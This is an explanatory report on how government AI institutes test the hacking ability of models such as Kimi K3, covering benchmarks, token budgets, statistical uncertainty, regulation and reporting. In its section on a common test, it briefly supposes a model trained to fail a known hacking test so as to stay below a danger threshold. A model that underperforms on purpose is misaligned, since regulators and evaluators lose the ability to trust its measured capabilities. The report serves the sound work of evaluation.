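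K3 did better on the network. It finished one run, so its other nine must have averaged about 15 steps. Claude Opus 4.6, released about five months earlier, had averaged 16 steps on the same range with the same limit of 100 million tokens. K3's result therefore fits AISI's estimate that open models lag by four to seven months. The counts of finished runs are weaker evidence. Comparing one success in ten with seven in ten gives a p-value of 0.02, and comparing it with six in ten gives 0.06.

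The institutes switched off the American models' system-level safeguards, and K3's own safeguards did not stop it from attempting exploits or attacks, so refusals probably do not explain the gap.

CAISI also placed K3 on its scale of overall hacking ability, using item response theory, but it had only ExploitBench to go on. If each flaw counts as one task that K3 solves 32% of the time, the standard error is roughly

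174 / √(41 × 0.32 × 0.68) ≈ 58 points

The standard error for K3 is 58 points. Two standard errors either side cover nearly a fourfold range in its odds of solving a task, and that range doesn't allow for K3 being better or worse at other kinds of hacking than at browser exploits. Testing K3 on another 285 tasks would cut the standard error to about 20 points if it solved 40% of them.

AISI planned to run K3 on its short tasks and ranges once Moonshot published the weights. Moonshot has since published them, according to TechInformed, but none of the posts AISI listed up to late October has a title about follow-up tests of K3.

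The joint test also produced only one result per measure, so readers don't have to reconcile two conflicting scores. But they can't tell from it how closely the institutes would have agreed if each had tested K3 alone.

### Practitioners' objections

Some security practitioners who discussed the result online thought it understated K3's ability. One suspected that K3, which uses a lot of tokens, hit the limit on The Last Ones while it was still making progress. AISI counts reread text towards the limit, so this commenter thought its 100 million tokens equalled only about 5 million in other tests.

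That estimate is of the right order. If each turn adds 1,000 tokens to the transcript, 250 of them written by the model, a run reaches 100 million after about 447 turns, and CAISI's weighted count for the same run is about 2.2 million. AISI's method also penalises wordy models. If each turn adds *a* tokens, a budget of *B* lasts for about

√(2*B*/*a*) turns

so a model that adds 2,000 tokens per turn gets 316 turns, 29% fewer than a model that adds 1,000. Summarising old text would soften this effect.

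The objection is weaker for the exploit results. CAISI's earlier version of ExploitBench limited the number of messages, not tokens. If the joint test did the same, a token limit can't explain why K3 never achieved code execution.

The same commenter argued that AISI doesn't get the best performance out of unusual models. He had found GLM-5.2 better at security research than Opus 4.6, though it gets worse as its transcript grows long. This is one person's experience, but it fits AISI's own view that AISI probably underestimated open models slightly.

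Others complained that the institutes did not name the leading American models. An average of 20 flaws with code execution is about twice the spring average for Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, so either the comparison group was stronger than those two models or the institutes counted successes differently.

### The international exercises

Ten members formed the International Network of AI Safety Institutes in November 2024: Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. They later renamed it the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (NAAIMES). An early exercise tested how well models follow safety rules in different languages, according to the Australian Department of Industry's *Improving international testing of foundation AI models* (2025).

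The third exercise, whose first results appeared in July 2025, included hacking. AISI led that part and ran the tests with the EU's AI Office and Australia, while Canada, Kenya and South Korea helped with the analysis. *International Joint Testing Exercise* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) gives the full account. It covers two open models, identified only as E and F. Each attempted the 40 tasks in Cybench and the 79 in InterCode, an easier public collection. The standard set-up allowed ten runs per task and 2.5 million tokens per run. The institutes then changed one setting at a time.

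| Setting | Values tried | Effect on success |
|---|---|---|
| Temperature (how random the model's choice of words is) | 0.55 to 1.15 | Model E did worse at high values; model F changed little |
| Token limit | 2.5 and 5 million, with smaller limits simulated | Almost no gain beyond 1 million |
| Runs per task | Up to 10 | Uncertainty fell over the first five runs, then levelled off |
| Prompt | Two alternatives | No significant effect |
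| Tools | No Python tool, or no command-line tools | No significant effect, but much higher token use |

The choice of benchmark mattered far more than any of these settings. Model E solved about 68% of InterCode runs but only about 11% of Cybench runs.

This exercise was careful, but its write-up contains an error. The key findings list model F as the one that got worse as temperature rose, while the analysis shows that it was model E. UK AISI's *International joint testing exercise*, a shorter account, repeats the error.

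The token results are relevant to the dispute over K3. Model E hit the limit in about 81% of its failed Cybench runs, but doubling the limit barely helped because the model was mostly repeating itself. A high share of runs that reach the limit therefore doesn't by itself show that a model needed more tokens. A plot of K3's average progress against tokens used would be better evidence, since it would show whether K3 was still advancing near 100 million tokens.

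Faults in the tasks may have affected the comparison between the models. One InterCode prompt named a file "encrypt.txt" when the real file was "encrypt.py", and this caused four failures in ten attempts. Seah and colleagues searched the InterCode transcripts for signs of such problems and found them in 40% of model F's failures and 13% of model E's. In another set of InterCode runs, model F succeeded 56.5% of the time and model E 67.5%. If every affected run would otherwise have succeeded, the rates would be

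F: 56.5 + 0.40 × 43.5 ≈ 74%

E: 67.5 + 0.13 × 32.5 ≈ 72%

and the ranking would reverse. This is an extreme case, because models could still solve many of these tasks another way.

Members learned less from the exercise about how closely testers agree. The three institutes ran the standard set-up to check that their systems were consistent, but the key findings do not give the size of any difference between them. The design could have measured such a difference. With ten runs at each of 40 Cybench tasks and a 10.5% success rate, chance alone gives each institute's score an error of at most 1.5 points. A gap of more than about four points between two institutes would have pointed to a difference in their set-ups.

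In a separate part of the exercise, on fraud and leaks of private information, two AI judges disagreed with human reviewers in about 23% and 28% of cases. Hacking tests that rely on an AI judge also need to be checked against human reviewers.

### What shared software standardises

The institutes could share work because they used the same software. Inspect, AISI's evaluation program, handles requests to the model, tool calls, errors and logs in a standard way. The exercise also used CAISI's published version of Cybench, although the United States was not among the listed participants. Sharing code gives testers fewer chances to make different mistakes, and a common log format lets one team examine another's runs.

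Testers who all use Inspect can still use different tasks, prompts, token limits, numbers of runs and scoring rules. They may also receive different checkpoints, or test with the developer's filters on or off. The token limit alone can change a model's time horizon severalfold. Using the same software also doesn't correct errors in the tasks themselves, such as a wrong file name.

### Official guidance

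In January 2026, CAISI released NIST AI 800-2, a draft guide to automated benchmark tests. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* describes three groups of voluntary practices: setting objectives and choosing benchmarks, running the tests, and analysing and reporting the results. A companion paper, NIST AI 800-3, offers a statistical method for stating the uncertainty of scores. CAISI demonstrated the method with 22 models on three benchmarks, none of which covered hacking.

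NAAIMES published its own guide, *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models*, in July 2026. According to the guide, testers should always score answers in the same way, but they may need to prompt models differently to get the best performance from each. A test of maximum hacking ability can therefore be fair without being identical for every model, but readers must trust the testers to put similar effort into each one.

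The guide excludes tests of agents, which covers nearly all the hacking tests that matter now, though it notes that many of its practices apply to them too. One of its rules of thumb would also make results from small sets of hacking tasks imprecise. It advises testers to tune their prompts on 70% to 80% of the tasks and report results only on the rest, so that they don't fit their set-up to the tasks they report. For a set of 40 tasks, that leaves 8 to 12. If success rates on single tasks have a standard deviation of 45 percentage points, the standard error with ten tasks is about 14 points. The guide allows other splits, but testers with small collections would do better to tune on different tasks.

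Members agree that testers should explain their methods well enough for others to repeat them, but have not agreed on how flexible a report template should be, according to UK AISI's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations*. UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) reports that they plan to work on guidance on agents next.

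NIST is trying both common and custom tests. Its AI Technology Evaluation gives participants the same unseen data, metrics and scoring, but starts with image analysis (Defense One, 2026). Its draft framework from August helps organisations design their own evaluations instead of using "one-size-fits-all tests" (ANSI, *NIST Seeks Comments on New AI Evaluation Framework*, 2026).

### Legal duties

The EU's AI Act comes closest to requiring a common method. Article 55 requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to evaluate them with "standardised protocols and tools reflecting the state of the art". Developers can show that they comply by following a voluntary code of practice, which includes cyber offence among the risks they must assess.

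NAAIMES notes that Appendix 3 of the code's safety chapter requires evaluations to demonstrate internal validity, external validity and reproducibility. In a hacking test, these mean roughly that the score reflects the model's skill and not a fault in the task, that it gives some indication of how the model would perform on real networks, and that another tester could get the same result. The code does not prescribe a particular benchmark, token limit or pass mark.

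California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish a framework that explains how they assess catastrophic risks, but it lets them choose the tests. Before releasing a new frontier model, they must also publish a summary of those assessments and describe the role of outside evaluators. The risks include cyberattacks that a model carries out without meaningful human oversight and that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage.

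New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, also relies on published frameworks and incident reports. Illinois will require annual independent audits of large developers from 2028, according to *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) by the law firm Morrison Foerster. An audit may catch a company that breaks its own rules, but two companies can both pass while using different hacking tests.

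### One standard test

The case for a common test is strongest where a score has consequences. If every developer had to run the same tasks under the same limits, none could choose only the tests that make its model look good. Regulators could also compare a new model with its rivals without asking each company for special access. Anthropic, Google and Meta have all published comparable results on Irregular's CyScenarioBench, which shows that a common test is feasible.

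Saturation is the most serious practical problem. If a standard test saturated as suddenly as Zero Energy did, every tester would lose a useful measure at the same time. Test conditions can go out of date just as fast. A standard limit of 1 million tokens would have looked generous based on the 2025 exercise, but it would have been far too low for models released that November.

Publishing test tasks risks contamination and may help attackers, but keeping them secret prevents outsiders from checking them for faults. UK AISI reports that Canada's AI Safety Institute argues for openness about methods but would withhold hacking datasets. A trusted body could keep the tasks and let a few independent experts inspect them, though a developer would still receive any tasks that testers ran on its servers.

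A test that everyone must take also gives developers a reason to train for it. This pushes scores up on ordinary benchmarks, but it could push them either way on hacking tests, because a developer might want a high score to attract security customers or a low one to stay below a danger level. A model trained to fail on a known test format could still be dangerous in other situations.

Testers could avoid some of these problems by running a shared set of tasks alongside their private suites. If they replaced the shared tasks in stages, old and new tasks would overlap for a time, so testers could link the scores. The shared set would have to be fairly large, however. With 40 tasks that a model solves half the time, the standard error on CAISI's scale is about 55 points, which is small enough to distinguish generations of models but not close rivals.

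### What a report must state

Until a common test exists, the most practical improvement is for testers to report their settings in full. NAAIMES asks them to record many of the settings listed below. The other settings listed have changed hacking scores or made them hard to interpret.

| Item | What the report should give |
|---|---|
| Model | The exact version or checkpoint, who hosted it, and the numerical precision of its parameters |
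| Safeguards | Which filters were active, and how testers handled refusals |
| Tasks | The benchmark's version, the number of tasks, and any that testers removed as faulty |
| Scaffold | The prompts, tools, code version and internet access, and how it shortens old text |
| Elicitation | Temperature, reasoning effort, and how much tuning each model received |
| Budget | The limit, its unit, whether rereading counts, and the share of runs that reached it |
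| Attempts | Runs per task, and answers allowed per run |
| Scoring | Average or best result, partial credit, and the treatment of shortcuts and interrupted runs |
| Uncertainty | The margin of error, and whether it covers the choice of tasks as well as chance |

The Kimi K3 assessment covers part of this list. It gives the token limit and the number of K3's runs on The Last Ones, and makes clear that the American models ran without system-level safeguards. It does not give the number of runs per flaw or the turn limit for ExploitBench. Readers can compare K3's 32% with GLM-5.2's 24% in the same assessment, but they cannot safely compare it with the scores CAISI had published two weeks earlier.
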